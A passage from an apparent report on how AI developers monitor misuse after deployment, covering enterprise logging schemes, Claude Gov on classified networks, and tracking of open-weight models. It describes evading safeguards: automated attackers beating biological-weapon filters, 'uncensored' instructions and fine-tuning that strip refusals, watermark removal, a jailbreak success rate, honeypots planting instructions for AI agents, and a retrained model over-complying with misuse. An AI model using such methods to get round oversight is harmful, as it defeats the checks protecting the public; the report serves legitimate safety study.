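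- A thief is using stolen credentials, and the model is helping. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards prevent such help is wrong.
- A thief is using stolen credentials, and the model keeps refusing. The claim has held up.
- The hospital's own security team is testing its network with permission, so there is no misuse at all.
- An AI agent with an ordinary task has started breaking into a database. A claim about the model's own behaviour is wrong.
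- The monitoring software has made a mistake.

OpenAI could reasonably suspend the account in any of these cases and investigate afterwards. But to revise its safety argument, it has to know which case is true, and a category and a severity usually aren't enough to determine that. If the categories are fine enough, they might separate a disobedient agent from a thief, since OpenAI lists both among the risks that PSP should detect. OpenAI depends on the hospital to tell the other cases apart.

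Signals are more useful in aggregate. If high-severity cyber alerts per million requests tripled after OpenAI released a new model, with the same customers and monitoring software, OpenAI would have good reason to investigate, even though it had not read any customer's content. The trend could trigger a reassessment of a claim, but it would not prove the claim false.

Neither system helps in the pharmacist's case, because neither looks for wrong answers about medicines. PSP would probably never have stored the exchange. EFS would have kept it in the customer's storage, where the hospital might find it if it looked in time. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly called PSP a way to detect abuse and noted that OpenAI had never presented it as a record for investigating incidents.

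### Criteria and error rates

As of early September, neither company had disclosed what it counts as a "cyberattack" or as "unsafe". Without those criteria, an outsider cannot interpret a month with few alerts. A developer that raised its threshold for "high severity" in October would receive fewer alerts in November even if customers behaved as before.

The companies have a fair reason to keep their criteria secret, since publishing them would help attackers stay just below them. Anthropic gives this reason for removing parts of its public roadmap. But it is a poor argument for withholding the criteria from an assessor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with access to internal information, and they could ask for the criteria and a history of changes to them.

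Neither company gave an error rate when it announced its system. OpenAI's customers can appeal false alarms, and under EFS the customer's own reviewers can dismiss them. Neither process addresses missed attacks, which are the bigger problem for a safety argument.

Developers could measure how many attacks their monitoring misses, without reading customers' text, by staging attacks themselves. Anthropic has done something similar with its filters for biological weapons. It compared an automated attacker with people who had competed for rewards to get past the filters, using eight questions and three generations of filter. In all 24 combinations, the automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt, and it needed 24 to 48 hours, while the contest had taken weeks to months. Those filters check individual exchanges, so the result doesn't show how many attacks EFS misses. But a developer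 could similarly stage break-ins across dozens of test accounts and publish the share that its monitoring caught.

Customers could also help, because PSP and EFS leave text in the customers' own storage that ordinary ZDR would have erased. A bank using EFS could have its security team check a random sample of unflagged sessions and tell Anthropic only how many should have raised an alert. Staged attacks are a better test for serious misuse, which is so rare that most samples would contain none. Checking samples might still reveal more common problems, such as agents that ignore instructions to stop.

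### Whether customers would report what they find

These designs move much of the investigative work to customers. Gogia saw the August dispute as a disagreement over where the evidence should be kept. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI was content to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Under EFS, the customer holds both the alert and the case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

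Large banks can probably manage that. In reply to such worries, Anthropic says that enterprises have long monitored their own employees for wrongdoing, want help doing the same for AI agents, and have staff with the training and clearance to read sensitive material. This is a good reason to expect customers to investigate, but it does not explain why they would tell Anthropic what they found.

A customer that confirms an alert may have strong reasons to keep quiet. If its agent broke into a supplier's network, a written account could end up in a lawsuit or with a regulator. If a thief used its credentials, it may have to admit to weak security. It could also lose access to the model if it tells the developer. Some customers will report anyway, because they need technical help or want the model fixed.

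OpenAI invites customers to share information when they appeal, want to explain legitimate activity or are helping to investigate verified abuse. Customers blocked by mistake are the most likely to accept, since they need their accounts back and have nothing to hide. OpenAI would therefore receive many wrongly flagged conversations in which its model had behaved well, and few in which the model had done harm.

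A contract could correct some of this bias without exposing any text. It could require customers to report the outcome of every alert as one of a few fixed answers, such as "false alarm", "misuse that the model refused" or "misuse that the model helped". Neither company mentioned such a requirement when it announced its system.

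## Models run on customers' own or classified networks

A customer that keeps its own logs under Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still sends every request to a model that the developer or a cloud company runs. Other customers run the model on machines they control, which is called an on-premises deployment. The deployment is air-gapped if those machines have no outside connection. A hospital might choose an on-premises deployment to keep patients' records in the building, and an intelligence agency may need one because its secrets cannot leave a classified network.

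### How a closed model gets there

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, so to put a model on a customer's network, they need to supply a working copy without giving the file away.

A developer can sell its model with protected hardware. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's building, and advertises Nvidia servers with confidential computing for it. Confidential computing stops a cloud company from reading a customer's data, and it can also stop a customer from copying the developer's weights.

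A developer can also place its model in a government cloud region. Amazon runs separate data centres for the US government's Secret and Top Secret work, and agencies can use a model there without holding its weights. Other developers license the weights to customers under contracts that limit how they can use them. Mistral and Cohere sell models that customers can run on their own servers.

An auditor can't tell from the label "on-premises" how much the developer can see. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a connected version, on hardware that Google manages and that stays linked to Google, and a fully air-gapped version. Google could receive error reports or usage totals over the link if the contract allowed it, but from an air-gapped system it receives only what somebody chooses to send. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists billing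 among the air-gapped version's components, so Google may not automatically get even the usage figures it would have for a customer with zero data retention. The air-gapped version already handles sensitive work. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced its approval for Secret military data, after an earlier approval for Top Secret data.

There may also be another company between the developer and the customer. Cirrascale, for example, hosts Gemini for businesses and public bodies, either connected or air-gapped. A hospital using this service would probably report problems with the model to Cirrascale first.

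### What the Claude Gov lawsuits established

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first frontier developer to deploy models on US classified networks. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, is the best-documented case of a closed model on such networks because of a dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Department designated the company a supply chain risk. The Department argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so the courts had to consider what Anthropic could see and do once the model was deployed.

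According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, the arrangement works like this:

1. Anthropic supplies a model to the Department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud companies and the Department test it, using prompts that imitate real work, before approving it. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
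3. The model then stays the same until a new one replaces it. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts.
4. A monitor records risk scores for prompts. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but only as a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Department uses Claude. These facts deserve a lot of weight because the Department had a strong motive to contest them. Its original risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but the Department backed away from that claim during the lawsuit.

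The district court ruled for Anthropic on most points. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Department's exclusion of the company under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

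The two courts disagreed about the law, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic has a great deal of influence over a disconnected model before delivery and almost none afterwards. A safety argument for such a model therefore has to rest mostly on what the developer knew at delivery.

### Vetting people instead of filtering requests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) disclosed that the company did not require its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on Claude Gov. The main Claude Gov model at the time was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic normally protects with those classifiers.

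Anthropic relied on the government's vetting instead. Claude Gov users on these networks need Secret or Top Secret clearances, which involve initial and continuing checks, and must work on isolated networks from approved locations. Anthropic was willing to serve as many of them as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances. Its other exemptions were much smaller, covering up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere.

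There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Filters that block questions about pathogens would hinder people who work on biodefense. Also, if a cleared employee asks how to make a weapon, the employer can probably trace the question because it was asked on a work network.

Vetting lowers the chance that a user has bad intentions, but gives no protection when it fails. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. A classifier might stop someone like that, and each request it blocked would be evidence of a possible attempt. Anthropic cannot see even a count of such attempts on Claude Gov.

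Anthropic had lightly retrained the model to refuse less often in classified settings. In Anthropic's tests, the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic found little or no change in deception or sabotage.

### How news of military use got out

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Six weeks later, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic told Axios that it could not comment on Claude's use in any specific operation.

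A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software. In court, the Department described a comment that an Anthropic executive had made to one of its software vendors. The record doesn't show exactly what worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company didn't object to the use. The Department still listed the episode among its reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had no direct way to find out how the military used its model, and other developers with military contracts have probably noticed that the Department held a question to a business partner against the company.

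A Fox News Digital story carried by WRGA News at the time cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic had "visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it followed the company's policy. The court record differs, and it is better evidence because both sides accepted it. The source may have meant that Anthropic's partners kept it informed, in which case its knowledge depended on what they chose to tell it.

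Journalists also revealed that the military had used Claude in the conflict with Iran. Tom's Hardware, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the uses included intelligence assessments and target identification. A developer can learn from such stories that its model is in use somewhere it did not expect, but it can rarely learn how well the model worked. Reporters are much more likely to hear that Claude was used in a famous raid than that it mistranslated an intercepted message.

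### Other terms for classified work

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The developers did not all accept the same terms.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates its own filters. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it independently verify that the Department does not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

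Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says that the contract gives Google no right to control or veto what the government does, and that the contract's full details are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Google is entitled to see.

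| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | A monitor that scores prompts and cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| What the developer sees | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough, OpenAI says, to check its red lines | Not public |
| Developer's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers | Not public |

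OpenAI published its account during a dispute over whether it had accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, so it had reason to describe its safeguards favorably. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has much better evidence about classified use than Anthropic had.

A cleared researcher who finds that a model confuses one person with another in surveillance records may not be allowed to tell the uncleared colleagues who train the next model, let alone describe the fault in a published safety argument. A filter may also lack the context to recognise a forbidden use, because a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters.

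### What the operator can see

An operator, the organisation that runs the model, can often investigate harm far better than a developer. If the hospital runs the pharmacists' model on its own servers, it can keep each question and answer for as long as it likes, and it also has the prescription and the patient's chart. A developer with 30 days of ordinary logs would have only the question and answer, and would lose those before a slow harm appeared. The hospital can also put the same question to the unchanged model a year later.

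So the hospital is well placed to notice harm, recognise the AI's part in it, identify the model and find the record. The step most likely to fail is writing a report and getting it to the developer, which has no logs of its own.

A single operator also sees few cases. If a model gives the same dangerous answer about one rare pair of drugs once a year in each of 200 hospitals, staff at each hospital see one odd case and may blame the pharmacist. A developer with everyone's logs could search for the two drug names and find all 200.

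The complaints that do reach the developer are probably a biased sample. A refusal stops somebody's work, so it is likely to produce a complaint, but a user who gets help that the model should have refused has no reason to complain. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic became aware of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Claude Gov had the opposite fault of being too willing to help, which Anthropic found by testing.

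Anthropic told the district court that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. This is decent evidence that Claude was useful to them but weak evidence that it caused no harm, because Anthropic depended on those same customers to report any harm.

Some customers may not be free to report a model's faults to its developer. An officer who reports a bad targeting recommendation to an uncleared engineer could commit a crime by describing the target. A bank doesn't face that legal restriction, but the prompts that would explain a fault may reveal its trading strategy.

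### Old versions and unrealistic tests

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model, and its risk report classed Sonnet 4.5, on which Claude Gov was based, as a legacy model. A customer that tests each model before approving it will usually run one that is some months old. This can be safer, since new versions can introduce faults and older models are often less capable of doing serious damage. But a flaw the developer has fixed for everyone else can remain on a disconnected network, and evidence from commercial users is increasingly about a different model.

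The developer also cannot recall a dangerous version from a customer's network, whereas it can switch off a cloud model for everyone. It can only ask the customer to remove the version, and the customer may take a long time to agree and longer to act. After the Defense Department declared Claude a national security risk, it gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the model.

If a report does arrive, the developer may be unable to reproduce the fault. It can keep an identical copy of the model, but the operator has the documents, connected software and instructions that surrounded the bad answer. This lack of information also weakens testing before release. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that limited visibility into government use made it harder to test in conditions realistic enough to be confident of catching a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour planted by an adversary. The Department's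 own tests partly make up for this because its testers know what the work looks like, but the tests help Anthropic only to the extent that the Department shares the results.

### Duties to report back

The contract language OpenAI has published does not require the Department to tell OpenAI about incidents. The district court's account of Claude Gov mentions no such duty either, and Google's terms are classified. OpenAI's announcement says the Department plans to convene a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials, which might become a place to raise incidents. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that finds a serious incident involving a high-risk system must inform the system's provider. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and the provider may be a software firm rather than the model's developer.

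Developers could use contracts to ask for information that gives away very little. A developer could send test questions with each new version, and the operator could run them on its own system, with its own software and instructions, and send back only the scores. The scores would show whether the model behaves differently in its real setting, though they would not reveal an incident. For Claude Gov, the Department could also report how many prompts received a high risk score each month. The monitor already records these scores, so the remaining obstacle is permission to release the monthly count.

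## What can be seen of open-weight models after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who is using the model and has no partners to ask, because anyone can download the file and use it without contacting the developer. Anthropic cannot see how the US government uses Claude Gov either, but it knows who the customer is and has partners it can ask.

### What happens to a published model

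Suppose the software firm in the pharmacy example replaces its closed model with an open-weight one. Before a pharmacist types a question, the model may have gone through several changes of hands:

1. The developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.
2. Other people compress the weights so that the model runs on cheaper machines. A model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only about 4 gigabytes at half a byte.
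3. Someone fine-tunes a copy, which means training it further on new examples. The examples might come from drug leaflets, or they might train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.
4. Hosting companies offer the original and some of the altered versions over the internet.
5. The software firm rents one of these versions from a host, or installs a copy on the pharmacies' own computers.

Either way, the developer has no log of the pharmacist's question. A hosting company may have one and can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. If the firm installed its own copy, any record is on the pharmacies' computers. Some developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, also sell direct access and can monitor that traffic, but a customer they ban can switch to another copy the same day.

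Developers can't withdraw a model once it is published. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page, and other users reposted copies on the site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences permitting any use were losing share on Hugging Face to licences with acceptable-use policies. These policies give a developer grounds to act against users who violate them, but don't help the developer detect violations.

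Some uses of open-weight models leave no record that anyone could collect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. If the model misjudged a disease and a crop failed, the developer would probably never hear of it, even though the farmers aren't hiding anything.

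Researchers have looked for other ways to find out what people do with open models. They count downloads, study traffic, scan the internet for servers, set up decoys and collect samples of harmful output.

### Downloads and derivatives

Download counts are the easiest figures to get. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of them.

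Download counts only loosely measure how much a model is used. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for a particular file, usually a small configuration file, as a download. A testing system that requested that file once an hour would add about 720 downloads a month without running the model, while a bank that downloaded the model once and copied it to 500 of its own machines would add one. Users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, also reported "all-time" totals that fell from one day to the next.

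Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated systems inflate the download counts, especially for small models, and that large deployments and rival download sites lower them. They argue that the trends still hold because other measures of use show the same trends. This is a good defence of their main finding, that Chinese models have overtaken American ones, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know how many people use its model for medical advice. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also make up about three-quarters of the downloads, so the total provides little information about larger models, which are usually more capable of serious harm.

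Developers can pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers some business customers a log of each request's time, country and region, the software that made it, and a scrambled code in place of the user's name or IP address. A developer could learn that the same unnamed user in Ghent downloaded two of its models on Tuesday, but not what that user did on Wednesday.

Hugging Face also lets observers trace some of a model's descendants, because people who upload a modified model can name its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used this kind of information to draw family trees across 1.86 million models, and found 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. The original developer's safety tests may be a poor guide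 to how such a model behaves, especially if one of the modifications removed its refusals.

Family trees contain only what people upload. Somebody who fine-tunes a model for fraud has no reason to publish it, and neither does a bank that trains one on its own documents. Private versions can carry a great deal of traffic. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on its customers' customised models. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

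### Traffic through model routers

A model router is a service that passes requests from other people's programs to many models. Routers record which model handled each request, and these records are a closer measure of actual use than download counts.

OpenRouter is one of the largest services that pass users' requests to many different AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open models' share had grown to about a third by late 2025. The researchers could not read any of the prompts or answers. They worked from metadata, such as the time, model and number of tokens, and from topic labels that OpenRouter's software had attached to about one prompt in 400.

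These labels would be a poor way to look for misuse. The software sorts prompts into subjects such as programming, translation or roleplay, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Requests to break into a network and requests to defend one would probably both count as programming. OpenRouter also labels only the prompts of users who agreed to it in return for a discount, and people planning a crime have reason to decline.

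Routers also differ in who uses them. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that in August 2026 open models handled 56% of the tokens on a router run by the software company Vercel. Some of the difference from OpenRouter's figure is probably growth in open models' share over the intervening months, and some comes from who uses Vercel.

Router data covers only part of the market for hosted models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put OpenRouter's traffic for all models, open and closed, at 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22. At 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone, Fireworks would process 280 trillion a week. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of such figures, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

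The coverage may improve. Hugging Face used to route requests for hosted models itself, but in November it handed language-model requests to OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). OpenRouter passes requests to more than 80 hosting providers, so it could notice a customer who moves between hosts to avoid bans, but it could not see models that people run on their own laptops.

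### Scans for exposed servers

Researchers can find some privately run models by scanning the internet. They usually look for Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own machine. Ollama normally answers only requests from that machine, but many owners, deliberately or by accident, set it up so that anyone on the internet can reach it without a password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a scan by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year, ending in February 2026. They requested each server's list of models and software version but, for ethical reasons, did not send the models any questions.

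| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of scan | 293 days | 362 days |
| Addresses found in total | 175,108 | 152,137 |
| Addresses seen once | 36% | 26.4% (on one day only) |
| Lasting core | About 23,000 hosts | 6,619 addresses, each seen on at least 180 days |
| Most common model families | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma3 |

The headline totals are much larger than the number of servers running at any one time. Xu and colleagues found about 13,000 on an average day. They counted internet addresses, and a home computer's address can change over the year, so some machines probably appear in the total more than once.

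The daily figure also omits many servers. Xu and colleagues scanned only Ollama's default network port, and note that they could not see servers behind firewalls or on private networks. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier scan of every port, found that more than a quarter of exposed servers used other ports. If the same proportion held during the year-long study, Xu and colleagues missed at least 4,400 exposed servers on an average day. Neither kind of scan can find a model that its owner has secured properly, as a careful criminal would.

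SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to ignore its safeguards. This share doesn't measure the rate of misuse, because the company could count only instructions that appeared in a server's replies. A user could instead put similar instructions in the prompt, or start with a fine-tuned model that doesn't need them.

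Even when a scan finds a suspicious server, it may be hard to learn who is responsible. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. Strangers can also use an exposed server, so its owner may know nothing about the harm.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks like a vulnerable computer but exists only to record what visitors do. Security researchers have used honeypots for decades, and some now use them to look for AI.

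Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up decoys that contained hidden instructions for language models. A human attacker or a simple script would ignore the instructions, but an AI agent might follow them. The researchers also timed the replies, because a person who copies a question into a chatbot takes longer than an agent. In about three months they recorded roughly 8.1 million hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents.

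The result shows that the method can detect agents, but it predates the sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026. It is also only a lower bound on agent activity, because attackers can program an agent to ignore unexpected instructions. Attackers with a particular victim in mind have little reason to visit a decoy, so decoys mostly attract people who attack whatever they find. A positive result shows that the visitor was probably a language model, but not which one.

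Other decoys imitate exposed model servers. GreyNoise, a security company, reported about 91,000 attack sessions against its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced most of them in under two weeks. These sessions are evidence of people looking for models to exploit, but not of what they do with a model once they have one. Xu and colleagues also note that such reports usually cover a short period, so they can't show whether a problem is growing.

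### Captured samples

Security companies and government agencies sometimes capture a harmful program that uses an AI model. Two discoveries in 2025 show what such a capture can and cannot prove.

In July of that year, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. The malware sent written task descriptions to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service, then ran the commands that came back. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. Investigators could identify the model because the malware had to request it by name. Hugging Face could check its own records for the access keys that the malware used. The traffic did not pass through Alibaba, which made the model.

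A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model through Ollama to write its malicious scripts. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own prototype, and ESET confirmed that it had not seen the program used in a real attack. ESET had identified the model correctly, but there had been no victim, so any database that listed PromptLock as an incident would have had to remove it.

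Both programs asked a model for help while they were running. If a criminal instead has a model write a program in advance and sends only the finished program, the code contains no model name. Captured samples therefore overrepresent an unusual and conspicuous way of using AI.

Child-protection hotlines collect samples of AI-generated abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download the software they needed and then make images offline, with no opportunity for detection. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse, up from 13 in 2024.

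An increase that large is strong evidence that the problem has grown, even if the foundation also got better at finding such videos. The increase doesn't show the total number, because the foundation can count only what offenders share and somebody finds. Hash matching, which produced most of Anthropic's reports to the US clearing house, can't recognise a newly generated image until someone has reported it and added its fingerprint to a list. A generated image realistic enough to pass for a photograph may also be counted as one.

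### Which model made it

An investigator who finds a harmful text, image or program usually wants to know where it came from. The provider of a closed model may have the conversation, or at least the account, but if the material came from an open-weight model on a private computer, the investigator may have nobody to ask.

An output alone is rarely enough to identify the model that produced it. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so different models can write in similar styles. The same model can also write in very different styles, depending on its instructions. After a model generates text, an image or a program, people edit the text, crop the image or rewrite part of the program.

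Popularity is of limited help in identifying a fine-tuned model's parent. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026. Qwen would therefore be a reasonable first guess for any fine-tuned model, but that guess uses no evidence from the case.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. In one well-known method, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and the rest, and repeats this for every token. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate a score:

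z = (s − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, s is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of tokens on the green list. If γ is a quarter, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones. A text of that length with 100 green tokens would score 8.2, far above a typical threshold of 4. An ordinary text would pass that threshold about three times in 100,000. A text of 20 tokens with 10 green ones is also half green but scores only 2.6, so the method works badly on short messages.

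A closed provider can watermark a model's output with software that runs alongside the model, but anyone who downloads open weights can run them with different software that has no watermark. The developer of an open model would have to train the watermark into the weights. Researchers have done this for text and images, but further training can weaken or remove it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing approaches for open language models in 2025 and found that none reliably survived common modifications such as fine-tuning, compression and merging two models.

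Watermarks are still useful because many people never modify a model. A detector might find a good share of careless misuse. But it would be most likely to miss people who fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards, since the same fine-tuning might also remove the watermark.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. The developer trains the model to give a specific odd reply to a secret phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can test a suspect model by typing it. Jiashu Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that these fingerprints survived fine-tuning in the 11 language models they tried. A fingerprint could help a developer check whether a suspicious chatbot website runs on its model. It would not help trace a threatening letter or a piece of malware, because the investigator would have only the output and no model to test.

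### What Britain's cyber agency could infer

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published important field evidence about misuse of open models. Three of its officials reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined "agentic offensive frameworks" with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks let AI agents carry out attacks, though security teams originally built them to test defences. The resellers sell access to models without the provider's permission.

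The victims' records support several of the NCSC's conclusions. They show that attackers tested all of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession and that the weaknesses were already known. The frameworks also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can recognise them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named six of these frameworks.

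The records don't normally show which model was behind an attack. An AI agent's requests to its model travel between the attacker's computer and the model's host, and they never cross the internet if the attacker runs the model locally. The victim receives only the resulting attack. The NCSC may have other sources, such as seized computers or secret intelligence. But its account, as CyberScoop and Martin reported it, did not name any models, give the number of attacks, or separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access.

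That distinction matters a great deal for a safety argument. Resold access leaves traffic with the closed provider, which may be able to find the account, ban it and learn what went wrong, although one reseller's traffic could mix many buyers' requests. An attack using a local copy of an open model leaves the developer no record. A developer of open models could reasonably conclude from the NCSC's account that people were misusing open models in general, but not that they were misusing its own.

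CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups using AI agents, had more specific evidence. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference that attackers were using older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in after 90 minutes. Loui could describe the instructions as well as the damage, so CrowdStrike evidently had some record from the attacker's side, which victims rarely have.

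Other analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack. This also makes the attackers harder to identify, because investigators have traditionally linked attacks by recognising shared tools.

The NCSC's evidence is skewed towards attacks that are easy to notice, and Martin reports that the NCSC has warned that future frameworks may prioritise stealth. If they do, the number of reported attacks could fall while the real number rises.

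On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the start of the rise to that month. Either the rise began within days of Martin's report, or some attacks were already under way and victims hadn't yet noticed or reported them.

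Even when investigators correctly identify the model used in an attack, the attack might have been possible without it. The NCSC said the frameworks gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't have obtained otherwise, though they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. To blame an attack on the release of a particular model, an investigator would need to know what the attacker would have used without it. Other open models available at the time would probably have worked nearly as well.

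Developers of open models can get some indirect evidence from closed ones. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can complete. Misuse that Anthropic or OpenAI finds in its logs in March may therefore be a reasonable preview of what people can do with open models by the end of the summer. It probably understates the misuse of open models, since closed providers block many requests and ban many of the people who make them, and some of those people presumably switch to open models.

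### What outsiders can study

Supporters of open models can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a closed provider has better records of use but decides what to publish about them, while anyone can examine an open-weight model without permission and without the developer watching.

The ARC Prize Foundation would not let Anthropic store its secret questions, but it could use them to test an open model on its own machines. Researchers can also study how such a model works internally and remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. Developers can run these tests before release, but outsiders have less reason to be lenient.

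Outside tests have found serious faults in open-weight models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and DeepSeek could not have delayed or edited it. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

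Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data. In 2023, Stanford researchers were able to find images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a collection of image links that developers had used to train image generators, because the collection was public. But when Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

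Faults that outsiders find are useful in a safety argument because, like the pharmacists' marks on test answers, they don't depend on anyone reporting an incident. But an outside test can't show how many pharmacists rely on the model or how often they catch its mistakes.

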